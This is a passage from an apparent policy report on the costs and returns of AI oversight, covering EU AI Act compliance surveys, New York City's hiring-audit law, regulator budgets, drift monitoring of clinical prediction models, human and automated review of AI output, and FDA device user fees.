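The European Commission surveyed companies that had signed its AI Pact, a voluntary promise to meet some of the Act's requirements early. It received 44 responses in September 2025, about a quarter from firms with fewer than ten employees and nearly half from firms with more than 750. Signatories are probably better prepared than most companies, and they also have a stake in how burdensome the rules become.

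The clearest spending figures concern the duty to make sure staff understood AI, which the Omnibus has since softened. Of the companies that answered, 54% said they had extra costs because they were unsure what the law required, even though they had been taking steps to educate staff before it applied. About 36% put these costs at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000. The last two percentages are consistent with 36 answers, in which case the 17% represents six companies.

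This is a small piece of evidence that a duty can add cost without adding much oversight. The companies were already training people, and at least some of the new money was spent dealing with an unclear rule. The survey did not measure whether staff understood AI better afterwards.

Late standards have a similar effect. A fifth of those who answered expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools, and another 27% expected an increase of 20–50%. Given the percentages, at most 30 companies can have answered. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized businesses, 30% said their greatest difficulty was uncertainty about which rules applied, while 12% named a lack of resources, so clearer rules would help more of these firms than more money would.

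The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* has a larger sample on staffing, with more than 670 respondents in 45 countries. The IAPP, a membership body for privacy professionals, produced it with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The report found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance and that only 1.5% of respondents expected to need no additional staff for it. People who work in governance are likely to want more colleagues, and a sample drawn from the privacy profession probably includes more people who write policies than people who test models.

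Neither survey separates compliance from monitoring. The Commission asked about the cost of complying, and the IAPP asked about governance as a whole. A company that hired three lawyers and a company that hired three analysts to recheck its models could give the same answers. Black Book Research's hospital survey has the same problem because "governance and safety" was a single item.

### New York City's hiring law

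New York City has required outside audits of AI since July 2023, so there is some evidence about what such a law achieves. Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

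The audit's main calculation is simple. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

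The law relies on publication and sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can publish it and comply, although the employer may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Compliance money pays for a narrow audit, which doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who do the job well. The law also doesn't require anyone to monitor the tool between annual audits.

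For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. But the researchers could not say that the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some may not have used AI in hiring. Others may have decided that the city's law didn't cover their tool, because it applies only when the software's output is the only criterion, or outweighs or overrides other criteria. Employers can make that judgement without telling anyone, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

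Publishing an audit is also risky for an employer, because rejected applicants can learn from a low impact ratio that they might have a case. A lawyer could therefore reasonably advise the employer to claim an exemption if there is any doubt.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

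The fines could be large, but weak enforcement lowers their expected cost. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations could cost about $547,000. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and an employer has a 1% chance of being caught and fined the maximum. The expected fine is about $5,500, so an employer who cares only about the fine will skip the audit. The chance would have to reach about 3.7% before the expected fine exceeded the cost of the audit. In this case, spending more on the regulator might produce more audits than raising the fines would.

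### What the state laws on frontier AI require each year

Three US states have passed laws regulating the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

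New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it requires an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as a first for a state law.

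Some of these duties have more recurring costs than others. Most of the work on a framework comes in the first year. Incident reporting needs a permanent system, but a shorter deadline mainly changes how quickly staff have to act. California's risk summaries and Illinois's audits recur whether or not anything goes wrong, so money spent on them is more likely to fund regular checking.

An annual audit could still become a paperwork exercise if the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework. A developer that promised monthly tests of its models but ran only ten in a year would do worse in such an audit than one that promised a single yearly test and ran it. To avoid rewarding modest promises, the auditor would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

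Money is unlikely to be the main limit for these companies. A $2 million audit would cost a developer at the $500 million threshold 0.4% of its revenue. Staff time may be scarcer, because the people who understand a model well enough to answer an auditor's questions are often the people who test it. An audit could therefore take time away from testing.

### Regulators have fixed budgets too

Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, now also supervises many AI systems whose developer makes the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. It may have to examine training data and source code, handle complaints and serious incidents, certify some systems and impose fines.

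A financial statement released by the Council of the European Union with the November 2025 proposal estimated that the extra work would require 53 full-time posts. The AI Office could move 15 people from other tasks and needed 38 more. The estimated cost for 2027 was about €7.7 million, or €146,000 a post. The final law differs somewhat from the proposal, so these figures are only a guide to its cost.

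The Commission planned to find all the money within existing budgets. Most of the 2027 sum would come from the AI line of the Digital Europe programme, which pays for developing and deploying AI, so each extra euro for supervising AI would leave one less for promoting it. The final law says the Commission "should allocate adequate" staff and money to the AI Office, subject to the normal budget process, but it names no amount. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so imposing more of them will not give the AI Office more to spend on enforcement.

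Whether 53 people are enough depends on how many systems they have to supervise. At 1,725 working hours each, they have about 91,000 hours a year. That is 183 hours per system if they supervise 500 systems, but 18 hours if they supervise 5,000, which is less than the 49 hours Renda and colleagues allowed for a notified body to certify one system.

Other public bodies have very different budgets and tasks.

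| Body | Money or staff | Main AI work | Role in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 53 posts for the new tasks, on top of more than 125 staff in 2025 | Supervising general-purpose models and some AI systems | Can investigate and fine |
| Dutch Data Protection Authority | €3.6 million a year planned from 2026 for coordinating the oversight of algorithms | Tracking risks and coordinating other Dutch regulators | Enforces data protection law, and expected to share enforcement of the AI Act |
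| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million in 2025–26 | Testing advanced models and researching safeguards | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year | Voluntary testing and standards | None |

The British institute has by far the largest budget in the table, but it can't order a company to do anything. It needs expensive researchers and computing power to find out what advanced models can do. The Dutch authority's money has to cover a much wider range of ordinary systems, such as those used for welfare and hiring, though its other departments do some of that work. These budgets show that a government can spend heavily on testing AI without giving much to the people who enforce rules on its everyday use. The tasks of the four differ too much for the budgets to show whether any of them is underfunded.

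The European Commission reported that many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. The Council's document lists the difficulty of finding specialised staff as one reason to give the AI Office more of the work. That can save money if one expert team replaces several weak ones, but national authorities will still have to oversee hiring tools and most other everyday AI systems.

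### Do mandates add to voluntary checks or displace them?

Mandates probably add the most oversight where companies would otherwise do little and can expect an inspection. Clinical laboratories, for example, pay for quality control to keep their certificates. New York City's law met neither condition well. It produced some published audits that might not otherwise exist, but many employers could decide for themselves that it didn't apply, and the city seldom checked.

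Where companies already check their systems, the money they spend complying with a mandate is more likely to go toward proving existing work. The 2021 study reduced its cost estimate by about a third on that assumption. Outsiders need this proof to tell a careful company from a careless one, but it protects people only if a regulator has enough staff to read it and act on it.

Paperwork is most likely to displace monitoring when the same few people do both. Suppose two analysts spend all of their combined 3,450 working hours a year monitoring ten systems, and a new law requires a technical file for each system. At the study's figure of 150 hours per file, the paperwork takes 1,500 hours, or 43% of their time. Unless the company hires help or automates some of the writing, monitoring falls by the same share that year. It should partly recover in later years, when the analysts only have to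 update the files.

The EU's delay gives researchers a chance to start measuring whether compliance work displaces monitoring before the duties begin. Hiring tools come under the high-risk rules in December 2027, eight months before AI in medical devices. Companies could start recording the hours they spend on monitoring and documentation now. If monitoring then fell among makers of hiring tools in early 2028, without a similar fall among device makers, that would be good evidence of displacement. Device makers may start preparing early, so the comparison would work best if the records began well before either date.

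## Whether more money buys better monitoring and human review

Monitoring that a hospital gives up for paperwork, or never funds, matters only if it would have prevented harm. Extra money helps only if it pays for a check that finds a fault, somebody acts on the finding, and the repair works. In the log model, these conditions determine *a*, the weight of the harm that oversight prevents.

### How the Penn Medicine model declined

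The University of Pennsylvania's cancer model prompts a doctor to have an end-of-life conversation when a patient's predicted risk of dying within 180 days is 10% or more. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
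|---|---|---|
| Appointments flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of patients who died that the model had flagged) | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Appointments with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Appointments by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |

KFF Health News reported a decline of 7 percentage points, which is probably the 6.8-point fall in the share of appointments flagged. Sensitivity fell further, by 16.5 points, although the overall death rate was similar in both periods.

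The likely cause was a drop in testing. In late 2020 the model gave an average risk of 1.5% to patients without recent laboratory results and 14.0% to those with them, so some very ill patients probably received low scores because nobody had tested them. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, adds that the model's overall ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients did not markedly decline. If so, lowering the 10% threshold might have restored many of the missing prompts without rebuilding the model.

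A randomised trial of the prompts, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, gives some idea of how the lapse affected patients. Among 20,506 people with cancer, the prompts raised the share of high-risk appointments that led to a conversation from 3.4% to 13.5%. The share of patients who had chemotherapy or similar drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. If the hundreds of missed prompts came to 300, about 30 patients missed a conversation and about nine had late drug treatment because of the lapse. These estimates are rough because the trial measured the effect of the whole programme rather than of a single prompt.

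Measuring sensitivity would have revealed the problem too late. It takes 180 days to learn which patients died, so the results for June 2020 would have arrived in December, when the model's scores were already returning to normal. But the hospital could have counted the flags every week. The clinics averaged about 2,300 appointments a week, so the flagged share would normally vary by only about one percentage point by chance. A fall of 7 points would have been noticeable within a week or two. It would have given the hospital a reason to investigate, though it would not have proved that the model was at fault, since patients might really have been healthier.

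### What it costs to detect a decline

To check whether a model is flagging the right patients, somebody has to find out which patients had the condition, often by reading their charts. Counting flags won't show that the model has started picking the wrong patients if it still flags as many as before.

Suppose a sepsis model had a sensitivity of 80% at launch. The hospital wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and that detects a real fall 80% of the time. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.) The number of true sepsis cases it needs is

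n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ is the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives (0.658 + 0.386) / 0.1 = 10.44, and squaring that gives 109 cases.

If 5% of patients have sepsis, a reviewer has to read 20 randomly chosen charts to find one case. The table assumes ten minutes a chart and the earlier rate of $87 an hour.

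| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Charts to read | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 2,180 | 363 | $32,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 418 | 8,360 | 1,393 | $121,000 |

Even the easier test takes about 360 hours, roughly three times the 115 hours Stanford's staff averaged per setting. Detecting a fall in sensitivity half as large costs nearly four times as much, so a hospital gets very little certainty from the first few thousand dollars it spends on chart review and only a slightly finer test from the last few thousand. The formula also assumes the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the old sensitivity from a sample too, it needs about 231 cases from each period to detect the fall to 70%.

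A small hospital may have too few patients to monitor a model quickly, whatever its budget. If the model assesses 50 patients a week, only two or three of them have sepsis, and collecting 109 cases takes about ten months. Detecting the smaller fall would take more than three years. More money can't shorten these times unless the hospital uses it to pool data with other hospitals. A hospital with 5,000 patients a week would collect the 109 cases in three days.

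More frequent testing produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests ten tools every month at the 5% significance level should expect six false alarms a year even if all ten are working perfectly. Staff have to investigate each alarm, and may start to ignore them.

### Reading fewer charts

Random sampling is wasteful here because 95% of the charts belong to patients without sepsis. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring in stages. A hospital first tests whether its patients' data have changed since launch, and some of these tests need no chart reading. If they have changed, the hospital tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin the hospital chose in advance. It then looks for the patient groups most affected.

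For the stages that do need a reviewer's judgement, the hospital can select the most informative charts for review, such as those where the model's predictions are least certain. It can also use cheap substitutes for that judgement, called surrogate labels, such as billing codes or laboratory results.

Suppose a search for certain antibiotics and blood tests picks out 10% of patients, and this group includes 90% of the sepsis cases. Within the group, 45% of patients have sepsis, so a reviewer can find 109 cases by reading about 242 charts. That takes 40 hours, while finding as many cases without the search would take 360.

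The search may miss the same unusual cases that the model misses, which would make the model look better than it is. Reading another 200 charts from the remaining patients would take 33 hours and probably turn up only one case. The hospital would still save about 80% of the reading time, but it would rely heavily on the search. It would also have to measure the model's original sensitivity the same way to make the comparison fair. Dolin and colleagues warn that surrogate labels can be noisy and can become less reliable over time.

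The number of cases needed also depends on how large a fall the hospital would act on. The test above looks for any fall. If the hospital would act only on a fall of more than 5 points, and the true fall is 10, it needs about 482 cases to show that the fall exceeds 5 points, over four times as many as before. A hospital that would act on evidence of any fall can therefore spend much less on monitoring than one that requires evidence of a larger fall.

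Few developers seem to plan for this work. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which found that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some of the other companies may have had plans they didn't publish.

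### When a worse score doesn't mean a worse model

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to predict which of its more than 5 million primary care patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died in that time fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between 2016 and 2020. The higher false alarm rate meant 18,288 extra false alarms. Sensitivity did not change notably.

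But the outcome had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. When fewer patients go into hospital or die, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms even if the model is no worse. If the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate had stayed at their 2016 levels, the rarer outcome alone would have brought the 18.3% down to about 14.9%. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from the rarer outcome, and a hospital that paid to rebuild the model because of the decline might have seen little improvement.

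The weekly count of flags would have worked at Penn but not here, because the threshold here always flags the riskiest tenth of patients. From 2016 to 2018, before the pandemic, there was no significant decline. Kolla and colleagues also rebuilt the model without the variables most associated with the drift, but this did not reduce it. Repairs sometimes work better. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study in which updating a model for acute kidney injury improved its performance.

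Monitoring may find nothing for years and then be very valuable when patients' behaviour, the software or the laboratory changes suddenly. This is a good reason to run cheap checks all the time and review charts only when those checks show a change, though this approach could still miss a slow decline in a model whose inputs are stable.

### How often people catch AI mistakes

Human review depends on the reviewer noticing wrong answers. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

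| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so the study is a poor guide to error rates in a real clinic. But the effect is large, and other experiments have found effects in the same direction. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

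People judge an AI's output better when that is their only task. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

Evidence from clinics is more mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Clinicians kept about 42% of these recommendations out of the final notes, but 67 remained. In 118 visits, the AI fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events related to the AI.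 Harmful advice in the notes therefore does not necessarily injure the patient, and a review that misses half of the bad advice may still be good enough for some tools.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of an AI system called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up findings, in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually spotted the hallucinations, and they and the AI together made fewer errors overall. This is the best evidence here that paying a doctor to review AI output can work, though many of the hallucinations were mild and the reviewers knew the subject well.

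Whether review is worth its cost depends on how common and how serious the errors are. A check is worth making if

q × d × L > c

where q is the share of outputs with an error, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the harm from an error that nobody catches, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a doctor spends $2.50 of time on each AI-drafted note, 3% of notes contain an error, and the doctor catches 44% of them. Checking 100 notes costs $250 and catches 1.3 errors, or about $190 for each error caught. That is a bargain if the error is a wrong drug and a waste if it is a misplaced comma. If the tool improves until only 1% of its notes contain an error, each catch costs about $570. Review of every output becomes harder to justify as tools get better, unless the remaining errors are more serious.

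### What time, experience and training change

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The same groups may also gain most from a good tool. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. A hospital that gives a tool to junior staff and also relies on them to catch the tool's errors may get less oversight than it expects.

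*Counting the Bandages* (2026) directly measured how many more errors extra checking catches, although its reviewer was an AI model rather than a person. The reviewer checked drafts that reported financial figures for three companies, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer was good at guessing where the error was. Each lookup after that added 8 or 9 percentage points on average. The figures are imprecise because there were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, but they suggest that a third of a full check might catch about half the errors.

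The same experiment shows how to decide whether to do a full check. Nine lookups at three minutes each take 27 minutes, and the reviewer was told to count a missed error as ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check is therefore worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

Extra time helps human reviewers only if they know what to look for. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that used a computer to answer questions. They missed small but important errors when they used the standard display of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Such a display would save the hospital some reviewer time, but the extra confidence could be dangerous.

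Evidence on training is thinner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI support when they are also trained in how AI works. But training could help doctors make better use of good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

Choosing a different AI system can also reduce human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 100,000 outputs, at $2.50 a review, the second system would save $24,000. A hospital that compared only accuracy and price would miss this saving.

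### What automated review saves

AI can now do much of the scoring at a very low price. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe, a tool that turns a recorded visit into entries in the patient's health record. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, the company that makes it. Each test case needed a scoring guide listing what a good note should contain. A guide written by a clinician cost about $29.50, while one written by a language model cost about $0.02.

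Twenty clinicians still spent 919 hours over five months, including training. For each case they read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-drafted notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria to tell the two apart. A second clinician then repeated the work independently. The clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to reduce to a list of criteria. The $29.50 figure implies a rate of $100 an hour, which makes their time worth about $92,000, compared with about $25,000 for all the computing.

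Most of that clinical work doesn't have to be repeated for each update. Once the guides existed, testing a new version of Hyperscribe on all 823 cases cost about $3,600. That makes frequent testing affordable for a developer, but less affordable for a hospital that would have to write its own guides first. One test showed that sending simpler tasks to smaller models would cut running costs by 20–30% without a measurable loss of quality. At a 20% saving, a $3,600 test pays for itself once the developer's annual bill for those models exceeds $18,000.

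The tests are weaker evidence that oversight improved the notes. The median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions, but nearly all the improvement came when the developers switched to newer models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models probably mattered more than their changes to the instructions. Clinicians' error reports fell from 79% of feedback in September to 30% in December, after engineers fixed problems such as attributing a relative's illness to the patient. But there was no comparison group, and clinicians chose what to report.

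### Where automated review falls short

An automated score is useful only if it agrees with good human judgement. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that an AI judge's ratings came close to doctors' ratings on questions from surgical patients. But the paper also warns that AI judges can favour their own outputs, and that one AI system may repeat another's mistakes.

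A second check adds less when it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose 300 of 10,000 notes contain errors, and a doctor catches 44% of them while an AI judge catches 60%. If they miss errors independently, both will miss about 67. If the judge catches everything the doctor would, both will miss 120, and the doctor's review adds nothing. A hospital can measure this overlap only by paying someone to carefully review notes that both approved.

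Human judgement is an uncertain standard. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that two doctors rating the same AI output commonly differ by 30–40% or more. Most of these researchers work for Google, which has an interest in scalable testing, yet they consider data from human experts essential for validating AI judges. They suggest letting several AI checks clear low-risk outputs and send doubtful ones to clinicians. This would save a lot of time, but clinicians would never see a faulty output that all the checks confidently approved.

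Monitoring may be even harder for AI agents that carry out long tasks in health records or billing systems. A hospital can compare a sepsis model's score with what happened to the patient, but an agent's work may involve many steps with no single outcome to check them against. Dolin and colleagues note that their statistical tests don't yet cover language models and agents, which can invent content and give different answers to the same request. As hospitals move from simple models to agents, the same monitoring budget may buy less protection.

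### Which spending shows a return

The case is strongest for cheap, continuous checks. Having an analyst spend two hours a month watching the Penn model's inputs and flags would cost about $2,100 a year. If this had restored all 300 missing prompts, each extra conversation would have cost about $70. If such a lapse happened only once in ten years, the cost would be about $700, which may still be reasonable for a conversation that can spare a dying patient unwanted treatment.

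Testing a tool before changing it is also worth the cost, at least for developers, because it can reveal savings as well as faults. Expert review can reduce errors, as it did in the cardiology trial, but it may not be worth the cost when reviewers are inexperienced, errors are subtle or most mistakes are trivial. Chart review can detect a decline in a model's performance, but this is useful only if staff can repair the model or stop using it.

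Much of the rest is untested. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that identified 77 organisational frameworks for governing medical AI and called for research on their effects. They conclude that evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients is limited. There is therefore little proof that committees, routine documentation and annual audits help, although some of them may be necessary for the checks that do work. For example, an analyst who finds a fault needs somebody with the authority to switch the tool off.

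On these figures, a hospital with ten tools and $50,000 to spend would do better to monitor all of them lightly than to check one thoroughly. Monitoring each tool for two hours a month would cost about $21,000. Four targeted chart reviews, at 74 hours each, would cost another $26,000. If the hospital used random samples instead, the money left after the light monitoring would not pay for even one review.

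## Ways to pay for oversight when the total cannot grow

Under a fixed budget, even $47,000 a year for light monitoring and a few chart reviews has to come out of other spending. A hospital can reserve part of its AI budget for oversight, hold back money for tools until staff have checked them, write monitoring into vendors' contracts, or share the work with other hospitals. A regulator can also charge developers a fee. These arrangements differ mainly in who pays and which checks the money covers.

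### Reserving a share of AI spending

If a board reserves a minimum share of AI spending for oversight, the departments that want new tools bear the cost. At the hospital that spends $220,000 of its $2 million AI budget on oversight, a 15% minimum would require $300,000, or $80,000 more.

The right percentage depends on facts that few hospitals have. In the allocation model, a 20% minimum is right for a hospital whose checks prevent a lot of harm (a = 20) but which counts only a quarter of that harm. Under the same minimum, a hospital that counts all the harm but whose checks prevent little (a = 5) would get only a quarter as much good from its last dollar of oversight as from a dollar spent on tools. No one can tell from the accounts alone which hospital needs the rule.

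A minimum defined as a percentage of software spending also shrinks when software gets cheaper, even though staff have just as many tools to check. A minimum number of staff hours per tool would avoid this.

The main objection is that a fixed percentage rewards spending rather than results. If checking an AI-drafted note takes $2.50 of a doctor's time, the hospital could reach the extra $80,000 by counting 32,000 checks its doctors already do as oversight. The board could also ask how many faults staff found and fixed, though staff might then report trivial ones.

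US law sets a minimum for what the FDA spends on inspecting medical device makers. The minimum is the amount it spent in 2002, raised by 5% each year since. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* puts the minimum for the 2025 fiscal year at $59.7 million and actual spending at $64.7 million. The minimum has tripled since 2002, regardless of what inspectors found.

The penalty for missing the minimum is badly designed because it leaves fewer people to do inspections. If the FDA spends too little on inspections two years in a row, it can no longer let accredited outside inspectors do certain ones. The FDA fell short in 2022, so those inspectors could not inspect any device makers in 2023. A hospital would do better to freeze purchases of new tools until its oversight spending caught up.

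### Releasing money only after a check

A finance department can instead hold back deployment money until staff have done a particular check. The tool's sponsor then has a reason to get the check done, and the project bears the burden, partly through delay.

Chile's national digital agency tests vendors' claims in an internal "sandbox" before full deployment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. Essentia Health, a mostly rural US health system, pilots every tool before expanding its use. Its chief medical officer, Gratia Pitcher, says in the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) that vendors often present polished products that don't perform as well in practice. These examples show that organisations can use conditional release, but there are no figures on how many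 bad purchases it prevented.

The main weakness of conditional release is that the incentive ends with the last payment. In England's chest diagnostics programme, many trusts struggled to supply figures once they had the money. Conditional release is therefore better for getting validation done than for getting monitoring done.

A hospital can extend the incentive by making each licence renewal depend on a new check. Schneck Medical Center in Indiana requires annual revalidation of all its AI tools. Stanford's team estimated that a repeat audit takes 75 hours. At that rate, auditing ten tools would take 750 hours a year, or 43% of one analyst's time, so a hospital may want to reserve full audits for its riskiest tools.

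Holding back money can also delay useful tools. The Open Contracting Partnership found that cautious approval processes often slow even low-risk government projects. Aaron Grigg, a doctor at Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon, warned in the American Hospital Association discussion that the slower governance moves, the more clinicians will turn to unapproved AI tools. A compromise is to release the money in stages, with more released each time the tool works well in another ward.

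### Charging device makers

Fees on developers can pay for a regulator's checks without drawing directly on a hospital's oversight budget. The United States has authorised fees on medical device makers since 2002. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the rates for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

| What the company pays for | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
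|---|---|---|
| Review of a device similar to one already on sale, known as a 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Review of a new type of device with no similar device on sale, known as De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Full approval of a high-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Annual registration of a site | $13,785 | $13,785, unless the FDA grants a hardship waiver |

More than 96% of AI-enabled devices go through the 510(k) route, according to the American Hospital Association, so most AI developers pay the lowest of the three review fees.

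The FDA collected $420 million in device fees in 2025, and fees covered 60% of the $683 million cost of reviewing devices, up from 48% in 2021. Most of this money pays for checks before sale. The law allows the FDA to spend fees on some studies of safety problems after launch, but not on device tracking, most enforcement after approval, or inspections unrelated to a review.

Medical device companies have helped to limit what their fees pay for. In the negotiations over the current fees, the FDA wanted to use fee money to improve how it detects safety problems in devices already in use. Schneider (2022), in *Device experts criticize MDUFA V compromise, call for postmarket funding*, reports that companies wanted Congress to pay for this instead, and the final proposal left it out. Companies benefit directly from faster reviews, but better detection of faults may reduce their sales.

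The FDA must negotiate each five-year deal with the companies that will pay. For the next one, it held talks with AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association from October 2025 to March 2026, and consulted patients, doctors and other experts monthly, according to the Federal Register (2026). NCHR, a research group that works with patient organisations, has objected that only industry is present at the negotiations themselves.

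Payments for speed can also distort the FDA's work. The current deal lets the FDA collect more if it meets certain review goals, and in 2025 it added $17.3 million for meeting a 2023 target for written feedback. The four device experts whose criticism Schneider describes warned that overburdened staff might authorise unsafe devices to meet the targets, or ask companies extra questions to pause the review clock. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because the FDA can measure how long a review took much more easily than which faults it missed.

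The experts suggested using unspent fees to monitor devices after launch. The FDA had $240 million in unspent fees at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, but only $19 million of that was left after prepaid fees, required reserves and existing commitments. That could fund some extra monitoring for a year, but not a permanent programme.

Fees can also replace public money rather than add to it. To prevent this, the law bars the FDA from charging fees if Congress appropriates less than a set minimum for its device work. Congress exceeded the minimum by less than $8 million in 2025, so a 2% cut would have left the FDA unable to charge fees. *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the next deal would add some flexibility when congressional budgets are tight.

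The user-fee deal in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* would raise about $580 million a year from 2028 to 2032, but Congress has to approve it before the current law expires on 30 September 2027. The deal promises more investment in the agency's digital health centre to keep up with AI devices, but would make no major change to what the fees pay for.

Another objection is that fees favour large firms. The $13,785 registration fee is 2.8% of revenue for a company that earns $500,000 a year and 0.003% for one that earns $500 million. Discounts on review fees help, and 51% of companies that submitted a 510(k) in 2025 qualified as small businesses. The next deal would let qualifying US small businesses avoid the registration fee without proving hardship. If the total stays the same, larger and foreign companies have to make up the difference.

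### What laboratory fees add

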